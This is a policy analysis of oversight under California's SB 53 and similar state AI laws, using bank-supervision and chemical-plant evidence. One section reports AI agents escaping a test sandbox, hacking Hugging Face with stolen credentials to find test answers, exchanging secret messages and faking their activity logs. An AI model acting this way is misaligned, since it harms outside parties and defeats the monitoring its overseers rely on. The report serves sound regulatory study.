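To measure the effects, the researchers matched each top-ranked bank in each quarter from 1991 to 2014 with two lower-ranked banks in other districts. The lower-ranked banks were similar to it in size, complexity, type of business and share of local deposits. A loan counts as non-performing if the borrower is at least 90 days late or the bank has stopped accruing interest on it.

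| Outcome | Top-ranked banks compared with their matches | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-performing loans, as a share of all loans | 0.48 percentage points lower, a fall of about a quarter | At the 10% level |
| Chance of a quarter among the worst 5% for such loans | Less than half | At the 5% level |
| Volatility of return on assets | About 40% lower | At the 5% level |
| Return on assets | Similar | No |
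| Growth in assets and loans | Slightly faster | No |
| Capital ratio | Similar | No |

So the more closely watched banks took less risk and made about as much money. The finding on growth is less certain. When Hirtle and colleagues also controlled for conditions in each district, top-ranked banks grew 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points more slowly. That difference was not statistically significant either, but the test could have missed a real slowdown of that size.

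Most of the benefit came in bad times. The two groups performed similarly in ordinary years, but around the recessions of the early 1990s, 2001 and 2008, the top-ranked banks had fewer bad loans and steadier earnings. Someone who evaluated the extra supervision after five calm years might have concluded that it did very little.

Hirtle and colleagues estimate that a 20% increase in supervisory hours is associated with a 9 to 10% fall in earnings volatility. That fall increases a bank's distance from default by about as much as extra capital worth 1.5 to 2% of its assets. They advise caution about these numbers because hours are only a rough measure of attention and don't measure its quality.

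It is not clear how the extra attention worked. Top-ranked banks did not receive significantly more formal demands to correct problems, and they were no more likely to mention a risk committee or a chief risk officer in their filings. The researchers suggest that frequent contact with supervisors gives a bank's own risk managers more influence over its decisions, but they could not observe this directly.

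A bank's rank is not random, and one that dominates its district might have better managers or more to lose. Matching banks on local market share partly addresses this. The researchers also tried matching on recent profits, growth and market value, and the results were similar. Too few banks entered or left the top group for the study to compare the same bank before and after such a move. All three economists worked at the New York Fed, which supervises banks, but the objections to their method don't depend on who used it.

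The result is harder to apply to AI developers. The matched sample excludes the very largest banks because no lower-ranked bank elsewhere resembles them, and the biggest top-ranked bank left had just under $100 billion in assets. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about the giant banks with dedicated teams, which are the usual model for close supervision of AI. Bank failures were also too rare to analyse, so the researchers used bad loans and unstable earnings as warning signs. Nobody has an equally well-tested warning sign for an AI catastrophe.

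Differences in legal powers also complicate the comparison. Every bank in the sample, closely watched or not, had a supervisor who could restrict its growth, dividends and mergers if it ignored a warning. The study shows what extra hours of supervision add to those powers, so it cannot show what the same hours would achieve in an office that had to persuade an attorney general to sue.

The time records also suggest that a short list of firms does not guarantee that all of them get attention. Within a district, the five largest banks received almost twice as many hours as those ranked sixth to ninth, after allowing for differences between them. If an AI office divided its time the same way, the eighth-largest of ten developers might get rather little of it.

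### What a certain review is worth when the fine is small

Scrutiny can also work through fear of a penalty. A firm that is tempted to skip a safety step can compare what it would save with what it should expect to pay. The simplest version of the calculation is:

expected penalty = chance of review × chance that the review finds the fault × fine

Suppose California reviewed every large frontier developer every year, each review had a 30% chance of finding a given broken commitment, and a court then imposed SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. The expected penalty would be 1 × 0.3 × $1 million, or $300,000. That is 0.06% of annual revenue for a company that just reaches the $500 million threshold. For Anthropic, it is about two and a half minutes of revenue at the company's reported July 2026 rate of $65 billion a year. The 30% is illustrative because nobody has measured how often such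 a review would find a broken commitment.

A chemical plant faces a much smaller expected penalty. Of three settlements from late 2023 and early 2024 that EPA lists, two were for just under $400,000 and one was for more than $1.4 million. With a $400,000 fine, a 2.4% chance of inspection and the same 30% chance of detection, the plant's expected penalty is about $2,900. The developer's is roughly a hundred times as large, mostly because the developer is certain to be reviewed. That certainty multiplies the expected penalty by 41, while the higher fine multiplies it by 2.5.

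But having few firms to watch cannot make up for a low maximum fine, because the chance of review cannot rise above 100%. Once a regulator reviews every firm, more staff can increase the expected penalty only by finding more faults, and even perfect detection would raise it to just $1 million. If a developer could save $10 million by skipping a test and releasing a model sooner, a regulator that caught 30% of such lapses would need a fine of more than $33 million to make skipping the test unprofitable.

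The formula leaves out some losses the developer could face. A court might count one lapse as several violations, and customers or employees might leave after a public finding. It also covers only the regulator's role in catching and punishing violations. The bank study found lower risk without a significant increase in formal demands, so much of the benefit of close supervision may come from getting problems fixed early. But bankers know that a supervisor whose advice they ignore can do them considerably more harm than a $1 million fine.

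### Could AI developers have supervisors of their own?

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Wills proposes something close to the banking model. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, interview employees, sit in on meetings and ask for more data when something worried them. They would also decide how to respond. At first they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. None of the three state laws creates a regulator that can hold back a model.

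Wills's main argument is that nobody knows which AI risks will prove serious, so detailed rules written now may soon be obsolete, while a government that monitors developers closely can learn before it has to act. Wills also argues that because there are so few developers, the government would have the resources to monitor all of them continuously. This second argument depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

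Assigning twenty supervisors to each of ten developers would take 200 people. If each cost $400,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the total would be $80 million, or $8 million per developer. That is 1.6% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and about 0.01% for Anthropic. The same arrangement for every plant under EPA's programme would take almost 235,000 people. Continuous supervision is therefore affordable when a law covers so few developers, especially if larger ones pay larger fees. But covering few firms does not guarantee that a legislature will fund it. EPA's programme had only 493 high-risk plants in 2007, and EPA still had not visited most of them.

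SB 53 sets its threshold for a catastrophe at $1 billion in damage. To justify spending $80 million a year on preventing incidents of that size, supervision would have to lower the yearly chance of one by eight percentage points, which seems a lot to ask. For a $100 billion incident, a reduction of 0.08 percentage points would be enough. The case for supervision therefore depends on very large harms, whose probability is the hardest to estimate.

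Continuous attention is justified only if safety can deteriorate between scheduled reviews, which seems true of AI. Anthropic released five versions of Claude in about four months of 2026, so an annual reviewer would have arrived after most of them were already in use. A developer may also rely heavily on a model internally before releasing it. A chemical plant usually changes more slowly, and EPA requires an updated plan only every five years.

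Supervisors need to understand what they are reading, and AI companies can pay people with that knowledge far more than a government can. Wills accepts this and hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract good candidates anyway. But some of EPA's regional offices told GAO that they had lost experienced inspectors and struggled to replace them. When the EPA Office of Inspector General began its evaluation in November 2007, staff in four regions said that not all their inspectors had taken the required course, which EPA had not offered for several years. An AI office would need fewer people than a national inspectorate, but they would be harder to find, and losing two or three from a team of twenty would matter more.

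The bank study is reasonable evidence that closer supervision can reduce risk without obvious harm to the business. It comes from an industry with established risk measures and powerful regulators. Wills also warns that supervisors might use their discretion arbitrarily, leave companies unsure how to comply, obstruct useful products or grow too deferential to the firms they oversee. Their access to company secrets would make them a target for hackers, especially if one office supervised all ten developers.

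The number of developers also has to stay small. If it grew to fifty, giving each a team of twenty would take a thousand people. Bank supervisors already deal with this by giving the largest banks their own teams, while one group of staff may oversee a whole portfolio of smaller banks. An AI regulator could do the same, but it would know less about the newcomers.

Private auditors can also help a regulator with a small staff oversee more, and Illinois will require every large frontier developer to have one from 2028. EPA's 2024 rule also made some plants hire outside auditors, but in February 2026 the agency proposed either dropping that requirement at once or keeping a modified version for ten years. EPA estimates that dropping it would save the plants about $7.5 million a year in total, or roughly $640 for each plant in the programme.

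## What regulators can check under the frontier AI laws

A regulator with ten firms to watch has time to study each one, but it also needs the power to demand evidence, staff who can judge that evidence, and some way to act on what they find. Bank supervisors have all of these, but the three states with frontier AI laws have given their offices much less. Most of the close scrutiny of AI developers in 2026 came from officials using other laws.

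### The power to demand evidence

California's Office of Emergency Services has very little power to verify developers' claims, that is, to check them against evidence the developers did not select. Developers send the office incident reports and confidential summaries of internal-use risk, but SB 53 does not let it inspect a developer or demand the test results behind a summary. Its power to write rules is also narrow. Under the statute's text, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the office may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. It has no general power to add to what developers must report.

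The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, but someone has to discover the breach first. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases.

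Whistleblowers therefore matter more than they would under a law with inspections, but late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number of people it protects. Contractors lost protection, according to a California Legislature analysis, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported the same change. A contractor who runs safety tests for a developer may be as likely as any employee to notice that the developer has broken a promise.

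In July 2025 the bill still required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final act has no audit requirement.

New York's office will receive much the same filings, but it can ask for more. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the Department of Financial Services can require extra information in a developer's disclosure statement and can adopt regulations after public notice and comment. Morrison Foerster lists only four items that an incident report must otherwise include: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The office could probably adopt a regulation that requires logs or test results as well. Because it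 must seek public comment first, it may not issue any such rule until well after the act takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois leaves the checking to outside auditors, which its law requires from 2028. They can examine the basis for a company's published claims, but the company chooses and pays them.

### Ten positions in California and a new office in New York

The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed ten positions for SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Two would be at the Office of Emergency Services, at $618,000 a year. The other eight would be at the attorney general's Department of Justice, at $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that. In March the committee's staff recommended leaving both items open, so the final figures may differ.

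California would have ten people for five to ten developers, or one or two per developer, at a cost of less than $3 million a year. EPA had one inspector for every 335 plants. On paper, California would have several hundred times as many staff per firm as EPA had per plant.

That comparison makes California's oversight look stronger than it is, because EPA's inspectors visit plants and verify what they are told. The two positions at the Office of Emergency Services are for setting up channels for developers and the public to submit reports.

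The office has recruited at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement SB 53. Another of the report's writers has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI, so the state is competing for staff with the companies it oversees.

New York's office, known as DIGIT, got its first full-time employee in September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. The new deputy director, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act;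 the unit had a leader but was still hiring (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

DIGIT started late, but it has some advantages over its Californian counterpart. It belongs to a department that has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The developers also pay its costs, so it doesn't have to compete with other programmes for tax revenue.

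Illinois leaves the problem of hiring experts to the companies, which must find auditors with experience in frontier-model safety. Those auditors will probably come from the same small pool of experts that the state would hire from.

From 2027, three state offices will read nearly identical documents from the same few developers. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. With so few developers, the volume would be small, and an office without the right expert could borrow one. But *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) criticizes some state laws for restricting the sharing of internal-use assessments. Arnold and Llerena think the federal government would often be better placed to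 act on such information, especially when it concerns national security.

### What a state can do after it finds a fault

No state office can use these laws to stop a release or order a developer to fix a model. The main remedy is a lawsuit by the attorney general, and in California a court can impose a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. Late amendments lowered that maximum from $10 million, according to the legislature's analysis.

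Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use. That is true, but if the company's framework contains a promise to reduce such risks, the attorney general could enforce it. The company could, however, withdraw the promise by publishing a new framework with a justification.

The group cited New York's RAISE Act as a better example, because the version then before the governor required reasonable safeguards and restricted the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Amendments in March 2026 brought New York's text into line with California's, so most of that difference is gone.

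The frontier AI laws have almost no enforcement record. New York's and Illinois's acts are not yet in force, and California does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible for the California law, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with it. Pho (2026) reported her remark in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. At the time of the hearing, the law had been in effect for seven months and covered only a few companies.

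### The hack that California's law did not cover

The hearing concerned an incident at OpenAI that summer. The company was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software packages.

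KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, found an unknown flaw in that service. They gave themselves wider permissions and moved through the company's research network to a computer connected to the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and they broke into its systems with stolen credentials. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and shut the intrusion down itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July.

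SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident", which the statute divides into four categories. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

| Category | What makes it reportable | The Hugging Face hack |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Nowhere near either figure |
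| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no known injury |
| Deception of the developer | Subverts controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The hack seems to fit best under loss of control, but that category requires physical injury, which left deception as the only category that might apply. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, although KQED wrote that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test, as Arnold and Llerena point out, was designed to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, and nobody seems to have planned for an attack on a real company.

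In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that it was uncertain whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to finish the task. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation which found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faked logs mislead whoever is monitoring the system, so the case for deception is now considerably stronger.

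The remaining condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is harder to meet. The damage was limited, and Arnold and Llerena thought the event was too far removed from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss to qualify. But one could argue that the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and that this incident involved both. A court might accept either reading. California's Office of Emergency Services took the narrower reading. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

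Under this definition, a developer has to answer hard questions about deception and risk before it knows whether it must report anything. Outsiders can't check its answers without the facts of the incident, which the report was supposed to supply. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. Theft of a model and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Developers could send a short notice first and the details later, so that staff could deal with the emergency.

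The hack might still have broken SB 53, because a large frontier developer must follow its own framework, which has to cover internal use and incident response. If OpenAI broke a commitment on either, the attorney general could sue even though the incident was not reportable. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reported, however, that the incident fell outside the law's enforcement rules as well as its disclosure rules.

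Outside investigators have not settled that either, because OpenAI set the terms of their access. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards or its response had worked. They learned a great deal about the agents but much less about the company, and a regulator would need to know about the company to decide whether it had kept its promises.

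State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but that his work on the subject was unfinished. In September he shifted his emphasis, telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill", and that the people who had dismissed his warnings as science fiction had been wrong. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Either requirement might have helped, but an annual audit could easily have missed a fault in one internal test.

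OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and SB 53 did not require the companies to report any of these cases. So at least three of the five or so developers that the law most clearly covers had a serious failure of control that they could legally have kept from the state.

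### Can verification wait?

*Trust but Verify* defends California's decision to begin with disclosure. Singer and colleagues write that legislating early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices and requiring them to disclose the evidence, which legislators can use to write better laws later. Singer and colleagues consider the law unfinished and want California to build its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

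Americans for Responsible Innovation disagrees with them less than its paper's title suggests. It calls SB 53 a good first step but objects to copying the law at the federal level, where Congress might take years to correct a mistake. Both sides draw on the expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, which said that transparency without independent verification was insufficient. They differ mainly over how much anyone can learn from a law before somebody checks what the companies disclose.

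What regulators can check probably depends on the kind of evidence. Legislators can learn from published frameworks, without an inspector, how developers set danger thresholds and which commitments are too vague to enforce. But California learned about the Hugging Face hack, which was among the most informative safety failures of the year, from the companies' public statements. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, the state might never have learned about it.

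California has since added two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that create a state-recognised system of AI auditors and independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). These laws may help supply qualified auditors, but SB 53 still does not require a developer to hire one.

### Closer scrutiny under other laws

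State attorneys general already have broad powers to investigate businesses, and they have used them on OpenAI. On 12 June 2026, before the hack became public, New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). In August, 15 states led by Iowa told OpenAI to preserve all its material on the hack (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026).

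On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI for documents as part of an investigation, using a consumer-protection power that predates frontier AI laws. Alabama could therefore compel evidence about the hack, while the California office that administers SB 53 could only wait for a report that it did not think OpenAI had to send.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also opened an investigation, and he may have additional leverage over OpenAI. When the company restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with his office that included commitments on safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. The agreement covers only OpenAI, because OpenAI needed his approval, so it gives him no comparable leverage over other developers.

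The federal government has intervened more forcefully than any state. A June 2026 executive order set up a framework for giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order calls the framework voluntary and states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

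The withdrawal lasted 19 days. At the revenue rate Anthropic had reached by July, the company would take in about $3.4 billion in that time. If the two models accounted for a tenth of that and their customers did not switch to older models, Anthropic lost more than $300 million in sales, compared with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). A company with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that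 month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments.

Much like the state laws, these powers have a gap around internal testing. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and one of them was unreleased. An official who sees a model only in the 30 days before its release may first see it after such an attack. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts such tests outside the EU's AI Act.

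### Are a few named firms easier to pressure?

Governments can also press a small industry without using formal power. On 4 September, Wiener and two legislators from New York and Illinois publicly asked the leading AI companies to agree on a safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported. Later that month, executives of the top companies met President Trump in Washington and endorsed a policy of self-regulation, according to WilmerHale. A president could not bring together the owners of 11,740 chemical plants, or expect a promise from a few of them to change how the rest behaved.

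Some of the pressure on OpenAI had little to do with how few firms are in its industry. Any firm that has just had an accident stands out, and 15 attorneys general could have sent much the same letter to the owner of a refinery that had exploded. Having few firms to deal with helps a government most before anything has gone wrong, when it wants the same thing from all of them, such as early access to their models.

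It is hard to know whether this makes anyone safer. Officials can apply informal pressure for political reasons, or drop it when their priorities change, and the public may not find out what they asked for. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its model-testing framework. The federal government may also press the states. Spangler notes that Trump's December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

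Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains largely voluntary, a developer that offers information will attract more scrutiny than one that doesn't. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI after the company published an account of its own failure. The industry is so small that every other developer could see what that disclosure had led to.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as some bank supervisors work inside the largest banks. The government could also block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), which describes both powers. In early December the draft had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

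## Telling whether the law works when few firms are covered

An evaluator inside an AI company could see whether the company follows its framework. To tell whether the law had made the company safer, they would also need to know what it would have done without the law, which nobody can observe. Researchers can estimate that when a law covers many firms and leaves out many similar ones. State planning laws for chemical plants met both conditions, so the evidence about them is better than any likely to emerge soon about SB 53.

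### A study of 31,000 plants

During the 1990s, 14 states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used the difference between states to test whether the laws worked. Her data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register that began in 1987. Plants that use more than a set quantity of a listed chemical must report to it each year how much they release. She could therefore follow just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some under a planning law and some not.

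She tested whether plants under a planning law cut their releases by more, did more to prevent pollution, or reported fewer chemicals. They cut their releases by more and were more likely to undertake source reduction, which means changing materials or processes to produce less waste.

Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, report that planning mandates cut releases by 30%. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report that plants under a mandate cut releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants without one.

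According to Carrigan and Harrington, the difference was gone once the laws had been in force for six years. The regulated plants may have run out of cheap improvements, or plants in other states may have caught up, perhaps by copying them. If the other plants caught up, the regulated plants kept their gains and the comparison understates what the laws achieved.

All these figures depend on what plants reported to the government. Many reported releases are estimates, and companies estimate in different ways, as a paper in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004) points out. In *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, Bui (2011) argues that regulators cannot check the reported numbers. She found that reported releases tended to rise where states charged plants a filing fee, which may reflect a change in reporting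 rather than in pollution.

Another problem is that a plant that drops just below the reporting threshold can stop reporting, so its releases seem to fall to zero. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004), an account of the research project that produced Bennear's study, estimates that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

Comparing one group of states with another largely cancels out errors that are equally common in all states, but not errors that the law itself causes. A planning law makes plants track their chemicals more closely, and a plant that replaces a rough guess with a measurement may report a large change without having changed anything else. Bennear's result on source reduction is somewhat reassuring because it is in the same direction as the result on releases, but plants self-report source reduction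 too.

### Why the comparison needed plants without the law

Pollution was falling for many reasons in these years. In Bui's sample of about 7,150 plants, average releases were more than 39% lower after a state adopted a pollution-prevention programme than before. After allowing for fixed differences between plants and for changes common to each year, Bui attributed a fall of only about 12% to the programmes, which included technical advice, grants and fees as well as planning.

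The usual remedy is a method called difference-in-differences, which Ranson, Cox and colleagues explain in *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases*. The researcher measures the change in a group that the law covers and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar group that it does not cover. Suppose, with invented figures, that releases from regulated plants fell from 100 tonnes to 60, while releases from the other plants fell from 100 to 80. The estimated reduction due to the law is then 20 tonnes instead of 40.

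This comparison works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the law. In *Leveraging the Private Sector*, a review of a book to which Bennear contributed, Speir doubts that the planning laws caused the faster decline, because the states that adopted them had lower releases to begin with. That objection seems too strong, because the method compares changes and so allows the groups to start at different levels. But the gap does show that the two sets of states differed, and the cleaner states might have had stricter enforcement or keener managers, which could also have affected later trends.

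Comparing regulated places with unregulated ones can also mislead. *Evaluating Environmental Policies* (Bennear and Coglianese, 2004) describes a study of sulphur dioxide by the economist Michael Greenstone. Concentrations fell faster in counties under stricter federal rules. But when he accounted for other differences between counties, the effect of the rules was small and generally not statistically significant.

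The number of plants matters because any one plant's releases jump about from year to year with orders, new products and breakdowns. Over thousands of plants, most of that noise averages out. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of units, so an average over ten firms has about 56 times the error of an average over 31,000, if the firms vary equally. (Bennear's comparison was somewhat less precise than 31,000 suggests. A recession in one state hits all its plants together, and only 14 states had the laws.)

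Studying many plants does little to show whether a law works if the law covers them all at once. Paul Kleindorfer of the University of Pennsylvania analysed nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 chemical plants, according to Coglianese and Nash. He found, among other things, that plants whose parent companies carried more debt relative to equity had more accidents. But Speir found it still unclear whether EPA's Risk Management Program had improved safety. The programme is federal, so there was no state without it to serve as a comparison.

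### What ten developers can show

The frontier AI laws have both problems. They cover perhaps ten developers, and three states impose nearly the same duties on all of them. The dates differ between states, but each date applies to every covered developer at once. An evaluator could use DeepSeek or a start-up with no revenue as a comparison, but either would differ from OpenAI or Google in so many ways that the evaluator could not confidently attribute any gap to the law.

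Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, which covered every state and was running before most of the planning laws for plants. California's incident reporting began on the same day as its planning duty for AI developers, so the state has no earlier count for comparison.

Suppose, though, that someone did know the old rate. In this invented example, ten developers each average 0.5 serious incidents a year, so the expected total is five. The law halves the rate, which lowers the expected total to 2.5. Incidents happen independently, and an evaluator counts them for a year.

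Even if nothing had improved, the count would sometimes be low by luck. A common convention is to credit the law only if a count that low would have had less than a 5% chance under the old rate. With five incidents expected, the chance of one or none is 4%, while the chance of two or fewer is 12%, so the law passes only if there is at most one incident. A law that prevented half of all serious incidents would fail this test in about 71% of years.

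This chance of detecting a real effect is called statistical power. It rises as the evaluator collects more data:

| Years of data | Incidents expected at the old rate | Highest count that would credit the law | Chance of detecting a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 44% |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 66% |
| 4 | 20 | 12 | 79% |
| 5 | 25 | 16 | 87% |

Researchers often aim for 80% statistical power, which would take between four and five years. Reaching that in one year would require the law to prevent about five-sixths of all incidents.

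These figures are optimistic. If the evaluator had to estimate the old incident rate from one year of data before the law, the chance of detecting a halving in the law's first year would fall from 29% to about 12%. The calculation also assumes that the underlying danger stays constant for up to five years, though developers would release many new models in that time. And AI incidents may not be independent, because one flaw in a shared tool could affect several developers in the same month.

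If each of the 11,740 plants under EPA's programme had an accident rate of 0.01 a year, an invented figure, we would expect about 117 accidents a year. The evaluator would credit the law if there were 99 or fewer. If the law halved the rate, the expected number would fall to about 59, and the count would almost certainly be low enough to pass the test. If the law cut the rate by a quarter, the test would detect it about 89% of the time. Each plant's accident rate in this example is a fiftieth of each developer's, but the plants still provide far more information.

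The advantage of covering thousands of plants disappears for catastrophes. If each plant had a one-in-a-million chance a year of a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, there would be one nationwide about every 85 years, on average. Halving the risk would make it one every 170 years, a change nobody could detect in time to use the result. Data from ten developers would be no more informative. A decade without a catastrophe at any of them would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about 3% per developer. A 3% risk at each would still mean roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one catastrophe each year.

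### Evidence that does not need large numbers

**Case studies.** Robert Kagan of the University of California, Berkeley, and his collaborators studied 14 pulp mills in four countries. Speir recounts that Kagan interviewed managers and sorted them into five types, from "true believers" to "environmental laggards", before looking at the pollution data. That order matters in a small study because a researcher who already knows which mills are clean will tend to find their managers impressive. The true believers' mills had a quarter to a third as much water pollution as those run by "reluctant compliers". Even so, Kagan concluded that the industry's largest improvements over time had come from governments tightening their standards.

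Someone could study AI developers in a similar way by rating how seriously each one treats its framework before looking at its safety record. The record would be hard to assess because AI developers have no measure of safety comparable to the waste a pulp mill discharges each day.

**Tracing a release decision.** An evaluator could also follow one decision from start to finish. Suppose a framework requires the company to add a safeguard before releasing any model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological-weapons knowledge. The evaluator would check whether the company wrote the threshold before it ran the test, whether the result reached the people who decided on the release, and whether the release plan then changed. Emails or minutes might show whether they changed the plan because of the framework or because a customer had complained.

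That would show that the framework mattered, but not necessarily that the law did. If the same commitment was already in the company's voluntary policy in 2024, the most SB 53 could have done is make the company keep it. To find out whether it did, the evaluator would have to look for an occasion when the company wanted to drop the commitment and its lawyers objected.

Researchers can also disagree about what worked in a single case. An EPA initiative to clean up Boston's Charles River set a public goal for water quality, and an early study gave the goal much of the credit. Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson later argued that enforcement of ordinary pollution rules had played a major role, though Speir notes that the goal had spurred EPA to enforce them.

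Tracing a framework's effect on a company's decisions requires internal records. SB 53 does not require transparency reports to explain what the company had planned to do before it saw its risk assessment results. Illinois's auditors may see such records, but the act does not require them to determine whether the framework changed anyone's mind.

Near misses, or failures that cause no serious harm, are usually more common than accidents, so they provide more data. If the ten developers had 50 near misses a year instead of five incidents, a halving would show up more than 99% of the time. But the count also depends on how many near misses developers report. If the law halved the number of near misses and doubled the share that developers reported, the reported total would stay the same and the law would appear to have had no effect.

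The evaluator would therefore need to know how hard each company looked for problems, such as how much of its models' activity it monitored. Outsiders will find this nearly impossible to check because California's yearly summaries are anonymous. California's definition of an incident also leaves out many near misses, as the Hugging Face hack showed.

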